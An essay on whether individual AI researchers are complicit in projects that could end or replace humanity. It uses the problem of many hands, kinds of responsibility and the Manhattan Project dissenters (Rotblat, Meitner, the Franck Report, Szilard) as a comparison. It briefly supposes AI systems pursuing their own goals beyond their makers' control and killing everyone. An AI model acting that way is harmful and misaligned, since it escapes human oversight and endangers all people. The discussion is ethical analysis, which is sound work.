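# Complicity of Individual Researchers in Projects That Could End or Replace Humanity

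## What does it mean to ask whether a researcher is complicit?

Complicity is responsibility for contributing to, or joining in, a wrong committed mainly by other people. The getaway driver is complicit in a bank robbery, and the mechanic who tuned the car and guessed what it was for may be too. The robbery is the principal wrong, the main wrongful act or outcome to which the other acts contribute. Philosophers and lawyers have mostly studied complicity in wars, crimes and corporate disasters. The question now arises for people who build advanced AI, because some of them think the technology could end human life, and a few prominent figures in the field expect AI to replace humanity and think we should be proud of it.

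Jacob Coxon spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Both are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data, and a researcher who improves it helps make the next model more capable. Coxon resigned on September 8, 2026, and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people want), replied publicly that Coxon was correct, but did not resign himself. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

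According to Stanciuc, Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate given the pressure around it. He did not call it fake, so his complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. He also said that researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Not everyone shares the fear. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026), Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits says that the incidents so far have generally been security incidents, which have known remedies.

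If the fear turns out to be right, though, what would somebody in Coxon's old job be responsible for? That person did not found the company, raise the money or choose the release date, and did not want anyone dead. Their whole contribution might be a training method that saved a few weeks. It seems as wrong to say they are responsible for nothing as to blame them for eight billion deaths.

### The problem of many hands

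The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave this difficulty its usual name, "the problem of many hands", in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Many officials contribute in many ways to a government policy, so it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility for it to any one of them. Political philosophers had tended to overlook this because they imagined the official as a solitary figure agonizing over a dilemma, an image Thompson calls the "paradigm of the lonely leader" in *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004).

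Thompson rejects two common ways of dealing with the problem. The hierarchical model assigns responsibility to whoever holds the highest authority, and the collective model assigns it to the whole body, or to everyone in it equally. Either way, responsibility no longer depends on what particular people did. Thompson prefers to assess individuals by criteria that most moral theories share, under which people are responsible for an outcome insofar as they cause it and do not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Responsibility is then a matter of degree, so one official can be more responsible than another.

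Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, shows that whether any individual meets these criteria depends largely on how we describe the outcome. We may find no individual who caused the environmental harm of the Gulf oil spill, but several who failed to take the usual safety precautions in drilling the well. Similarly, it isn't obvious who at an AI company would be responsible for human extinction, but we might be able to name three people who approved the training run after the safety tests had failed. Having only bad options doesn't excuse everything either. Thompson suggests that regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but could still have insisted on more spending on safety.

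He also concedes that even after we give every individual their due share of blame, the enormity of the outcome may exceed the sum of the shares. This gap exists for an oil spill and would be greatest for human extinction, since it is hard to imagine that the faults people commit over any set of ordinary working days, however careless, could add up to it.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified the same problem in computing. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, describes the four levels at which she found it. First, no one person at a software company makes all the development decisions. Second, separate groups within and beyond the company write different parts of the software. Third, the finished program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable. Fourth, hardware also contributes, so after an accident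 it can be unclear whether the code, the machine or the connection between them was at fault.

The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists among the causes software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims of reliability, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports. The investigators found it hard to blame a single person, because each person's mistake might not have been fatal without the others.

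Machine learning divides the work among even more people. Cooper and colleagues describe how some people frame the task and choose the data, others pick the type of model, others train many versions and select the best, and others monitor it in use. Many products also start from a model pretrained by another company, where many more people worked on it. Even so, they consider tracing such harms "an addressable technical challenge, not an insurmountable epistemological barrier". That seems right for frontier labs, which can keep detailed records of who changed what. With good records we would know who worked on pretraining, but we would still have to decide how much each person should answer for.

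Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, and his colleagues define the problem of many hands differently. In their 2015 book, as quoted in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it occurs when we can reasonably hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any of its members responsible. They also describe it as a gap in the distribution of responsibility. Thompson thinks the responsible people usually exist but are hard to identify, whereas on van de Poel's definition there may be no such people, however well we investigate. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, had already objected that philosophers are too quick to announce such gaps, and that the gaps come mainly from the method used to look for individual responsibility.

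Van de Poel and his colleagues add that whether a gap in responsibility matters depends on why we are distributing responsibility. If the purpose is to punish, a gap means that a terrible thing has no culprit. A gap is arguably worse when the purpose is prevention, because then nobody has the job of stopping the terrible thing from happening.

AI may not open a further gap in responsibility, even if the killing is done by a machine acting in ways its makers could not control. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. A system that pursues its own goals is less like a bullet than her computers were, but the comparison still has some force, since someone who knowingly lets a tiger out of its cage cannot shift the blame to the tiger. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposed responsibility gap in AI reduces either to the problem of many hands or to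 the question of whether a collective can be a responsible agent. If so, the machine's autonomy leaves us with the same questions about the people who built it.

### Four senses of "responsible"

Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" has more than one meaning. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed this with a story about a drunken sea captain, retold in *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man is responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. He gets drunk every night of the voyage and is responsible for the loss of the ship with all aboard. The word means something different in each of those two sentences. Hart sorted its uses into his own scheme. For the question of complicity, it is useful to distinguish four senses.

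Causal responsibility means only that a person's act contributed to the outcome. The Therac-25 operators were causally responsible for the overdoses in this sense. One of them testified that she had grown used to the machine's many cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, and so failed to notice that it was set to overdose a patient. Her causal responsibility does not settle whether she was at fault.

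Culpability is how much blame a person deserves, given what they did, knew, intended and could have avoided. Hart's captain is culpable because he knew that lives depended on him and he could have stayed sober.

Legal liability is exposure to punishment or to a claim for damages, and a person can face it without being to blame, or the reverse. An Italian court convicted three Google executives of breaking data protection law over a YouTube video of four students assaulting a disabled person, though the executives had neither filmed nor uploaded it. An appeal court later acquitted them. Conversely, improving a model's pretraining is ordinary lawful work, whether or not it is morally wrong.

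Forward-looking duty concerns what a person ought to do from now on. The captain has it before the ship leaves port. A researcher who discovers that one of her company's safety tests gives false reassurance has it too. She ought to tell someone, even though she did not design the test and is not to blame for it. Thompson wants organizations to create such duties deliberately, by assigning particular people to monitor the organization's structure and recommend changes. If those people neglect the task, we will know whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the disaster.

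People switch between these senses, sometimes to their own advantage. When Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests came to light in 2015, its chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned. He accepted responsibility but denied wrongdoing, as Quartz's *When a company does something wrong* recounts. Those positions are consistent if he meant the responsibility of his office, but they leave open who was culpable.

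Duty matters more than usual when the possible harm is extinction. Liability requires a court, and accountability, by the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, which Cooper and colleagues adopt, requires a forum that can question the person who acted, judge the answers and perhaps impose sanctions. Neither would exist after an extinction, so anyone who wants to hold AI researchers to account for it has to do so beforehand, based on the risks they are creating and what they believe about those risks. Researchers can be blamed for creating those risks even if no extinction follows, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely has still wronged the people on the road.

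### Three kinds of project

The nature of a researcher's contribution also depends on the project, including its leaders' attitude to the possible end or replacement of humanity. AI succession means that AI replaces humanity as the main bearer of civilization, and a successionist is someone who welcomes or accepts that. Succession and extinction can coincide, but either could happen without the other. Humans might live on in a world that AI runs, or an AI might kill everyone and leave behind nothing that deserves to be called a civilization.

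A project is replacement-seeking if its leaders build AI so that it will replace humanity. It is replacement-accepting if they build AI for other reasons, such as science or profit, but expect it to replace humanity and do not see this as a reason to stop. It is risk-running if they regard human extinction as a catastrophe and try to prevent it, but still build the technology that might cause it.

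Richard Sutton has made the clearest successionist statements of any leading researcher. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial, error and reward. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton*, that succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable" and that we should be proud of giving rise to it. His talk abstract *The future of AI* likewise describes AI as the next big step in the development of the universe, to be met with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

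Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed, and he counts augmented humans among the possible successors, so it would be unfair to read his views as a plan to get rid of people. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, his new laboratory, Oak Lab, focuses on AI that learns from experience and hopes one day to run an agent on 20 watts of power. An engineer there works for a man who welcomes succession, but the company's stated purpose is something else. On the public record, Oak Lab is much closer to replacement-accepting than to replacement-seeking. It is hard to find anyone who runs a laboratory saying that replacement is the goal, so the replacement-seeking project is useful mainly as an extreme to compare the others against.

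Most leaders of frontier labs say they are running a risk that they are trying to reduce. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the software blogger paddo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said after Coxon resigned that he mostly agreed with him, but set out a plan under which the company would keep developing AI. Leaders have obvious reasons to present themselves this way, so their word is not conclusive, but Coxon's testimony supports their account. In posts quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he accused executives and senior researchers of toning down their language for the press while expressing fear in private. They would presumably not be afraid if they secretly wanted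 humanity to be replaced.

The difference matters to an employee. A replacement-seeking project aims to end human control, and a researcher who works on training and does it well brings that closer, exactly as the leaders intend. In a risk-running project, the same outcome would be a failure that the researcher and the leaders both hoped to avoid, so it is less clear what the principal wrong is. It could be the extinction, if that happens, or it could be the gamble of exposing everyone alive to a danger they never agreed to. Coxon's phrase about gambling fits the second reading, and if that reading is right, the wrong is already happening.

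### Who does the work

Causing an outcome, knowing about it and being free to act otherwise come in very different mixtures across an AI project. Five jobs cover most of the range:

- Chief scientist: sets the research direction, sees the important results early, and can delay a training run or at least object where it counts. The problem of many hands gives this person the least shelter, though even a chief scientist works under a chief executive, a board and investors.
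- Training researcher: makes the models more capable, as Coxon did. This person understands the technology well and has little say over whether the company builds it.
- Safety researcher: tries to prevent the catastrophe and may know more about the danger than anyone else in the building. The same work can also help the company to release its next model, so it may push in both directions at once.
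- Chip engineer: designs the processors, usually at a different company. No frontier model could exist without them, but the same chips also serve hospitals and weather forecasters, and the engineer may never have thought about extinction at all.
- Office staff: recruit, keep the accounts, run the building and cook the lunches. They have no technical part in the models and may know only what they read in the news.

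The list is not ranked by guilt. A recruiter who persuades ten gifted training researchers to join may speed up the project more than any one of them does, and a chip engineer who has read Coxon's posts knows more about what the chips might be for than one who has not.

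## What did the atomic scientists who objected do?

The Manhattan Project, the American and British program that built the first atomic bombs, employed more than a hundred thousand people. Most of them did not know what they were making, but the scientists generally did. Some of the scientists came to think that they should not be building the bomb, or that the United States should not drop it on a city without warning. One of them left, and a larger number stayed and tried to change the government's mind. A few other scientists had refused to join the project. We can now ask what each choice achieved, which nobody can yet do for researchers at frontier labs.

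### Rotblat's own account

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist who came to Liverpool in April 1939 to work under James Chadwick. He had already realized that splitting uranium atoms might set off an enormous explosion, and the thought tormented him. That August he went back to Warsaw to fetch his wife, Tola, and showed his calculations to his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, who found no mistake in the physics. Rotblat asked whether he should work on such a bomb. Wertenstein would not decide for him, but said he would not do it himself. Rotblat described the visit to the historian Martin Sherwin in 1989 (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*). Tola was too ill to travel, so Rotblat returned to England alone, days before Germany invaded Poland.

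Germany's invasion of Poland convinced Joseph Rotblat to work on an atomic bomb. According to the biography *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), he reasoned that if Hitler could get a bomb, only the threat of retaliation would stop him from using it, so the Allies needed one to ensure that nobody would. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Dawn; Interview with Joseph Rotblat* (1986), he told the broadcaster GBH that he took the idea to James Chadwick before he knew of anyone else in Britain working on it, and with two assistants began testing whether fast neutrons could sustain a chain reaction. He later felt more responsible than colleagues who had been recruited, because he had started of his own accord.

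In early 1944 Rotblat followed Chadwick to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where physicists were designing the atomic bomb. The rules required members of the British team to be British subjects. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, Rotblat refused to change his nationality because he meant to return to Poland after the war and rebuild Polish science. General Leslie Groves, who was in charge of the project, made an exception for him.

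*Rotblat Account*, an extract from Rotblat's 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", describes a dinner at the Chadwicks' house in March 1944 where Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but the Soviet Union was an ally, and thousands of Russians were dying every day on the Eastern Front while the Western Allies prepared to land in France. He had thought he was helping to prevent a Nazi victory, and now the head of the project apparently meant to aim the bomb at the people doing the most to prevent one.

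Rotblat also talked with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who used to come to his room at eight in the morning to hear the BBC news on Rotblat's special radio. Bohr sometimes stayed to discuss how the bomb would affect world politics, and he foresaw an arms race between East and West. Rotblat told Sherwin that until then he had thought only about the Germans and not about what might follow the war.

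Meanwhile Rotblat's reason for being there was getting weaker. The Americans had money, factories, a huge workforce and no enemy bombing them, and they still had not finished, so it seemed unlikely that Germany was ahead. Toward the end of 1944 Chadwick told him that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans were not working on a bomb, and Rotblat asked to go home.

Chadwick passed on the request, then told Rotblat that the intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a thick dossier on him. According to the dossier, Rotblat planned to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland, parachute in and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, though he had Chadwick's permission and the meetings had nothing to do with the project. But the dossier included dates and conversations that he could easily disprove, and the intelligence chief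 conceded that it was worthless. The chief still ordered Rotblat not to tell anyone why he was leaving, so Rotblat and Chadwick agreed on a cover story that he was worried about his wife, Tola. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. A few months later he learned that the Nazis had murdered Tola at the Belzec extermination camp.

### Why his colleagues stayed

Many scientists at Los Alamos had joined for the same reason as Rotblat, and in the essay he asks why they stayed when that reason no longer applied. The explanation they gave him most often was scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations would come true, and thought the debate about the bomb's use should wait until after the test. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, later spoke of the pull of "technically sweet" problems. Others believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the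 war with Japan, and put off their objections until peacetime. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat says that all these people together were a minority, and that most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide what to do with it.

Curiosity and the hope of saving lives both led people to postpone the question of how the bomb should be used. The test took place on July 16, 1945, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6, so anyone who waited for the test before joining the debate had only three weeks left. Waiting for peace meant having no chance to affect how the United States used its first bombs.

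Rotblat's list is one man's recollection and gives no numbers. He could not discuss the subject with anyone after he announced that he was leaving, so he pieced the reasons together from earlier conversations and from much later ones, when people had had time to find good reasons for what they did. The list also leaves out people who stopped thinking about their reasons for being there. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, told the BBC near the end of his life that in the race against time he forgot to think about why he had joined. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) recounts this and says that Feynman told the story rather ruefully.

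Rotblat did not claim to be a better man than those who stayed. He wrote of a similar situation in future, "I cannot guarantee that I would not behave in the same way." Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009) attributes this statement mainly to scientific precision and exact language. That seems too generous, because he immediately adds that we seem to abandon our concepts of morality once military action starts. He had watched this happen, and he concluded that we should prevent such situations from arising instead of trusting our consciences to work once we are in them.

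Rotblat also came to reject his original reason for joining the project, which was to deter Hitler from using an atomic bomb. According to *Joseph Rotblat*, he decided after the war that deterrence would not have worked, because Hitler would have used a bomb whatever the consequences. He had left the project because Germany had no bomb, but he now thought that even a German bomb would not have justified his joining.

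### How well does the story hold up?

Nearly all of this comes from Rotblat himself, writing forty years after the event. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) points out in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* that the story was apparently not on the public record until the 1985 essay. Rotblat also warned in the essay that he had left out personal elements, but that "their exclusion does not mean that they are unimportant".

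Groves's remark is the most quoted part of Rotblat's account and the least certain. In 1985 Rotblat recalled Groves saying that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, though he said he could not vouch for the exact words. In 1989 he recalled Groves calling this one purpose among others, which is much less shocking. The historian Barton Bernstein doubted Rotblat's memory of the dinner. Andrew Brown, Rotblat's biographer, suggested that Groves might have made the remark to test Rotblat's loyalty. Wellerstein finds the remark believable but notes "an element of being 'too perfect'" about it.

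Groves certainly held this opinion. In 1954 he testified at the hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance that within about two weeks of taking charge of the project he had come to see Russia as the enemy, and that he ran the project accordingly. So he probably did say something like this at dinner, and Rotblat had reason to take it seriously, even if he later remembered the words as blunter than they were.

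The remark is less likely to have made him leave. In a comment under Wellerstein's post, Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, used the general's appointment book to date the dinner. Groves visited Los Alamos twice in March 1944, and the later visit, from the 25th to the 29th, fits better. Rotblat then stayed for another eight months. Norris thinks the news about Germany is the more likely reason he left, and Rotblat's other interviews support this. Rotblat said in 1998 that he had realized soon after arriving that the Germans were unlikely to succeed, but kept working because he could not rule out that they had found a shortcut.

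Rotblat told Sherwin that the news reached him in October 1944. Sherwin was surprised, because the Allied mission searching Europe for evidence of a German bomb had not yet found proof that there wasn't one, and Norris says that Groves himself became convinced only around the beginning of December. Chadwick often heard intelligence early, so October is possible. A month or two either way hardly affects how we should judge Rotblat. It matters more that he worked for most of a year on a weapon he already suspected was unnecessary, and stopped within weeks of being fairly sure.

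Brown has raised a more serious difficulty, which Wellerstein reports from a 2012 talk. Brown thinks Rotblat's departure was not simply his own choice, because Chadwick also had reasons to push him out. French scientists working for the project in Canada wanted to return to Paris and see their former chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a known Communist. This alarmed Groves, the British and Americans quarreled, and it suited Chadwick to clear his team of non-British members. Rotblat was still a Polish citizen and hoped to return to Poland, which the Soviet army was occupying.

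Wellerstein first dated the French quarrel to after Germany's surrender, then corrected himself to say it surfaced in December 1944. If Rotblat asked to leave in October or November, as his account implies, the quarrel cannot have given him the idea, though it may have made Chadwick happier to see him go. His worry about Tola served as the cover story, but it was also real. Rotblat probably had several reasons to go. That makes him a less clear example of someone acting on conscience, but a moral reason can still be sincere when other reasons support the same choice. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, reaches much the same conclusion, calling the circumstances "far more complicated" than the essay but "no less noble".

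Some details of Rotblat's story are less certain. He wrote that a box holding all his documents vanished from the train between Washington and New York and never turned up. Yet his archive in Cambridge contains many of his papers from Los Alamos, and *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that these papers are inconsistent with some aspects of his account. This is a reason to distrust the more dramatic details, but not the main facts, that he asked to leave and did.

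Rotblat also kept closer ties to nuclear weapons work than the essay suggests. According to Brown's talk, after returning to Liverpool he spent several years teaching nuclear physics to people he knew would work on Britain's own atomic program. Chadwick also wanted him to collate the data that British scientists brought home from the Manhattan Project. He did not move to a medical college until 1950.

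Holdren (2005), a physicist who knew Rotblat, writes in the obituary *Retrospective* that he was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds, and most accounts of his life agree. But the army ordered Rotblat to hide his reasons, and they would have stayed secret if he had not written the essay. Another scientist could have left in 1945 for the same reasons but cited a sick parent, and we would have no way of knowing. It is safer to say that Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left on moral grounds.

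### Those who never joined

Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch had worked out how a uranium nucleus splits, which helped lead to the bomb. She was of Jewish descent and had fled Germany in 1938. When she was invited in 1943 to join Frisch and other British scientists at Los Alamos, she answered, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" The quotation is from Ruth Sime's biography of her, as cited in Today in Science History's *Lise Meitner Quotes*.

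Meitner refused to work on the bomb when nobody in the Allied countries knew that Germany would fail to build one. Rotblat thought that building the bomb was permissible under one condition and left when that condition no longer held, whereas Meitner apparently thought it was not permissible for her at all. A writer in The Wire Science argues that her refusal makes her more worthy of commemoration than Oppenheimer.

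Perhaps so, but anyone who believed in a German bomb could fairly have asked Meitner what would happen if every Allied physicist gave the same answer. Rotblat could answer that question, but his position required him to keep checking whether his condition still held, which Feynman forgot to do and Meitner did not need to do.

Franco Rasetti had been one of Enrico Fermi's closest collaborators in Rome, where they bombarded uranium with neutrons in the 1930s. He was teaching in Quebec when he turned down an invitation to join the project's Canadian branch. *Einstein, Sciascia, Majorana, Amaldi, e il Rapporto tra Intellettuali e Potere* (2007), an Italian essay on intellectuals and power, says that he abandoned physics knowing of Los Alamos and the bomb. He still held a chair of physics in the United States for years after the war, but his own research was on fossils, and he became an internationally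 known paleontologist. Late in life he also became one of the world's leading experts on orchids.

Rotblat changed fields for a similar reason. The bomb had convinced him that even pure research is soon applied, and he wanted to choose how his would be used, so he took up the medical uses of radiation. Both men had decided that declining one job was not enough if their ordinary research might contribute to the next weapon. Rasetti's solution was more thorough, since research on fossils is hard to use for harm, but Rotblat kept the expertise that later made governments and newspapers listen to him.

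Marnham notes in *Shadow of the Bomb* that Max Born, a founder of quantum mechanics, also refused to take part. Isidor Rabi turned down a senior post at Los Alamos, partly because he did not want a weapon of mass destruction to be the culmination of three centuries of physics, but he visited as an adviser and watched the test.

None of these refusals had any visible effect on the bomb, and all of them were private. During the war, a physicist who publicly explained why she would not work on an atomic bomb would have revealed that the project existed. After the war, in 1947, the mathematician Norbert Wiener published his refusal to help missile designers, so that others could read his reasons and argue with them.

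### The objectors who stayed

Most of the organized objection came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had built the first nuclear reactor and worked out how to make plutonium. According to Byers, this was because the Chicago scientists had largely solved their main problems by 1944 and had time to talk, whereas those at Los Alamos were racing to assemble a weapon. The younger scientists held seminars on the future of atomic energy even though the army had ordered them to meet only in twos and threes.

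Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at Chicago, had done as much as anyone to start the American project. He conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about a German bomb. In March 1945 he wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt about the danger to the United States once other countries had the bomb, and predicted that an enemy could smuggle one into each major American city by truck. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt asking him to meet Szilard, but Roosevelt died on April 12 without opening the letter.

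Szilard then went to see James Byrnes, soon to become secretary of state. Byrnes thought the bomb would make the Russians more manageable. Bohr had already met both Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 to argue for sharing the technology under international control. Roosevelt listened sympathetically, but Churchill angrily rejected the idea, and the two leaders signed a memorandum against it.

In June a committee of seven at the Metallurgical Laboratory put the case in writing. James Franck, a German Nobel laureate who had left after Hitler came to power, was its chairman. The other members were Szilard, Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg and J. C. Stearns. The Franck Report, dated June 11, 1945, runs to nearly 5,000 words. Its argument is mostly about strategy:

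1. The United States cannot keep the science of the bomb secret, so other countries will have bombs before long.
2. Once they do, Americans will be safe only if there is an international agreement to control the materials.
3. An unannounced attack on Japan would cost the United States public support around the world, set off an arms race and make such an agreement much harder to reach.
4. The United States should therefore first reveal the bomb by a demonstration in an uninhabited area.

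The first step proved right when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The third is the weakest, because Stalin already had a bomb program and Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team at Los Alamos, was giving him the designs. An arms race was probably coming whether or not the United States bombed Japan, but the committee did not know that. It also accepted that the United States might still use the bomb on Japan after a demonstration, if the Allies and the American public approved.

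The preamble also explains why scientists were giving political advice. The committee held that its knowledge of the science and its long preoccupation with the consequences "imposes on us the obligation" to suggest solutions. This is responsibility in the forward-looking sense. The seven said they had to speak because they knew something important that the people making the decision might not. They did not say that they were to blame for the bomb.

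Arthur Compton, who directed the laboratory, sent the report to Secretary of War Henry Stimson the next day. His covering memo said that a panel of scientists would consider the report within days, and complained that the report ignored the lives the bomb might save and the need to impress the world with the bomb's power. Byers shows that the report discusses both, and she suspects that Compton meant to blunt its effect.

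The panel consisted of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Compton. On June 16 it answered, "We see no acceptable alternative to direct military use." It could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. It also disclaimed any special competence in political and military problems, which is hard to reconcile with its firm recommendation of military use. If the panel was right about the limits of its competence, it should have described what a demonstration could achieve and left the recommendation to others.

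In any case, the report came too late. Ten days earlier, on June 1, the committee advising Stimson had agreed that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, and historians believe that Truman decided the matter with Byrnes later that day. The government had not told the seven scientists about the decision. Compton had told his senior staff that the committee existed, but apparently not what it was going to recommend.

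On July 12, the laboratory polled its scientists, and 150 people chose among five options. *The atomic bomb* (2026), a history of the scientists' dilemma, reports that Groves requested the poll.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is most effective militarily | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
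| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Make a public demonstration but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

*The atomic bomb* counts about 40 percent of the respondents as opposed or hesitant, which matches the total of the last three rows. Other groupings give very different impressions. Only 19 people, about one in eight, ruled out military use in that war, but 127 of the 150 wanted something other than the most effective military use straight away. The second option, which got the most votes (69), is also ambiguous. A "military demonstration in Japan" could mean an explosion over an empty bay or the destruction of a city, so people on both sides could claim those votes.

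The poll casts doubt on Rotblat's belief that most scientists had no scruples. Most of the scientists polled at Chicago preferred to warn Japan first in some way. They may have been unusual, since the dissenters were at Chicago. Perhaps many of the scientists Rotblat took to be indifferent also had opinions but had never been asked.

Szilard's petition went further than the Franck Report by making a moral case. He did not expect it to change the decision, but he wanted a large number of scientists to go "clearly and unmistakably on record as to their opposition on moral grounds". The final version, dated July 17, the day after the test, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused. It warned that the first nation to use atomic energy for destruction might bear the responsibility for an era of devastation.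 Seventy people at the Metallurgical Laboratory signed. Szilard asked Edward Teller to circulate the petition at Los Alamos, but Teller declined after speaking to Oppenheimer. He wrote back that he had no hope of clearing his conscience, and that no amount of protesting would save their souls.

Groves sought evidence against Szilard while Szilard was collecting signatures for his petition. The archival page *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* shows that Groves wrote that day to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's science adviser and Szilard's former employer at Oxford, to ask about a meeting between Cherwell and Szilard. The petition never reached Truman. Szilard sent it through the army, and Groves's office held it until August 1, when Truman was at the Potsdam conference and the bombing of Hiroshima was five days away. Mental Floss' *I Will Have Nothing to Do with a Bomb!* says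 that Byrnes declined to show Truman the petition, but this seems to confuse it with Szilard's visit to Byrnes in the spring.

### What leaving and protesting achieved

As far as anyone can tell, neither course delayed the bomb. Rotblat had been measuring the gamma rays that accompany fission, which was useful work, but the project did not depend on it. His departure could not set an example either, because his friends thought he was going home to look for his wife. Secrecy weakened him most here. He told Sherwin that he might have mentioned the Groves remark to one colleague, Martin Deutsch, but had otherwise kept quiet until he was back in Britain. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026, by contrast, he could publish his reasons, and a senior colleague who had decided to stay replied publicly that Coxon was correct.

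By leaving, he avoided contributing to the last seven months of work, after he had stopped believing in its purpose. His departure could not undo his earlier work in Liverpool, which had helped establish that a bomb was possible, and he seems never to have thought that it did.

The protesters had more people and more access than Rotblat, but no more success before Hiroshima. They did leave documents, and after the war many scientists argued openly for what the Franck Report had said in secret. Rabinowitch, who had drafted much of the report, helped found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, where Rotblat told his story forty years later. In 1946 the scientists' lobbying helped put atomic energy in the United States under a civilian commission. They failed to achieve their larger aim of international control, and the arms race they had predicted began.

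Rotblat spent the rest of his life on that problem. He helped set up the Atomic Scientists' Association in Britain and organized the Atom Train, a traveling exhibition about the good and bad uses of nuclear energy. He also proposed a moratorium on nuclear research. According to *Joseph Rotblat*, its harshest opponents were left-wing physicists such as Patrick Blackett, who objected that a pause would leave the United States with a monopoly.

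Rotblat's most effective single act may have come in 1955. The year before, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific had covered a Japanese fishing boat in radioactive dust. Using a Japanese scientist's analysis of the dust, Rotblat worked out that much of the bomb's energy came from fission, so it produced far more radioactive fallout than officials had disclosed. He published this finding despite official opposition, and it contributed to the public debate that led to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, under which the signatories stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

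That same year he signed a manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Einstein that called on governments to settle their disputes peacefully, and in 1957 he helped organize the first of the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War for private talks. *Joseph Rotblat* credits Pugwash with helping bring about the test ban, the Biological Weapons Convention and the treaty limiting missile defenses. It is hard to know how much of this governments would have done anyway. Times Higher Education's *Keeper of the Nuclear Conscience* (2012), a review of Brown's biography, calls the organization well intentioned but "sometimes poorly led", though it agrees that Rotblat and Pugwash deserved the Nobel Peace Prize they shared in 1995.

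Joseph Rotblat had influence in the 1950s because he understood bombs, partly from having worked on one, and was willing to say what he knew. His leaving Los Alamos probably contributed little, since hardly anyone knew why he had left until 1985, when Pugwash was almost thirty years old. Scientists who had stayed until the end could also speak about what they knew, and several of them came to Pugwash. So could scientists who had never gone, like Max Born, who also signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. After the war, whether a scientist had left, stayed or never joined seems to have mattered less than whether he was prepared to spend the next few decades working on the consequences.

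### Where the comparison with AI fails

The leaders of the Manhattan Project wanted to win a war and leave their country strong after it. They did not propose to replace humanity, and apart from an early fear that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, they had no reason to think the bomb they were building could end the human race.

Even Groves accepted that humanity came first. When Compton asked him whether he would put the welfare of the United States above the welfare of mankind, Groves replied, "You must put the welfare of man first," and then challenged Compton to name any agency that could serve it better than the United States. He may have been badly wrong about that, but he and the Franck committee were disagreeing about means. The committee could expect the government to care when told that a surprise attack would make Americans less safe.

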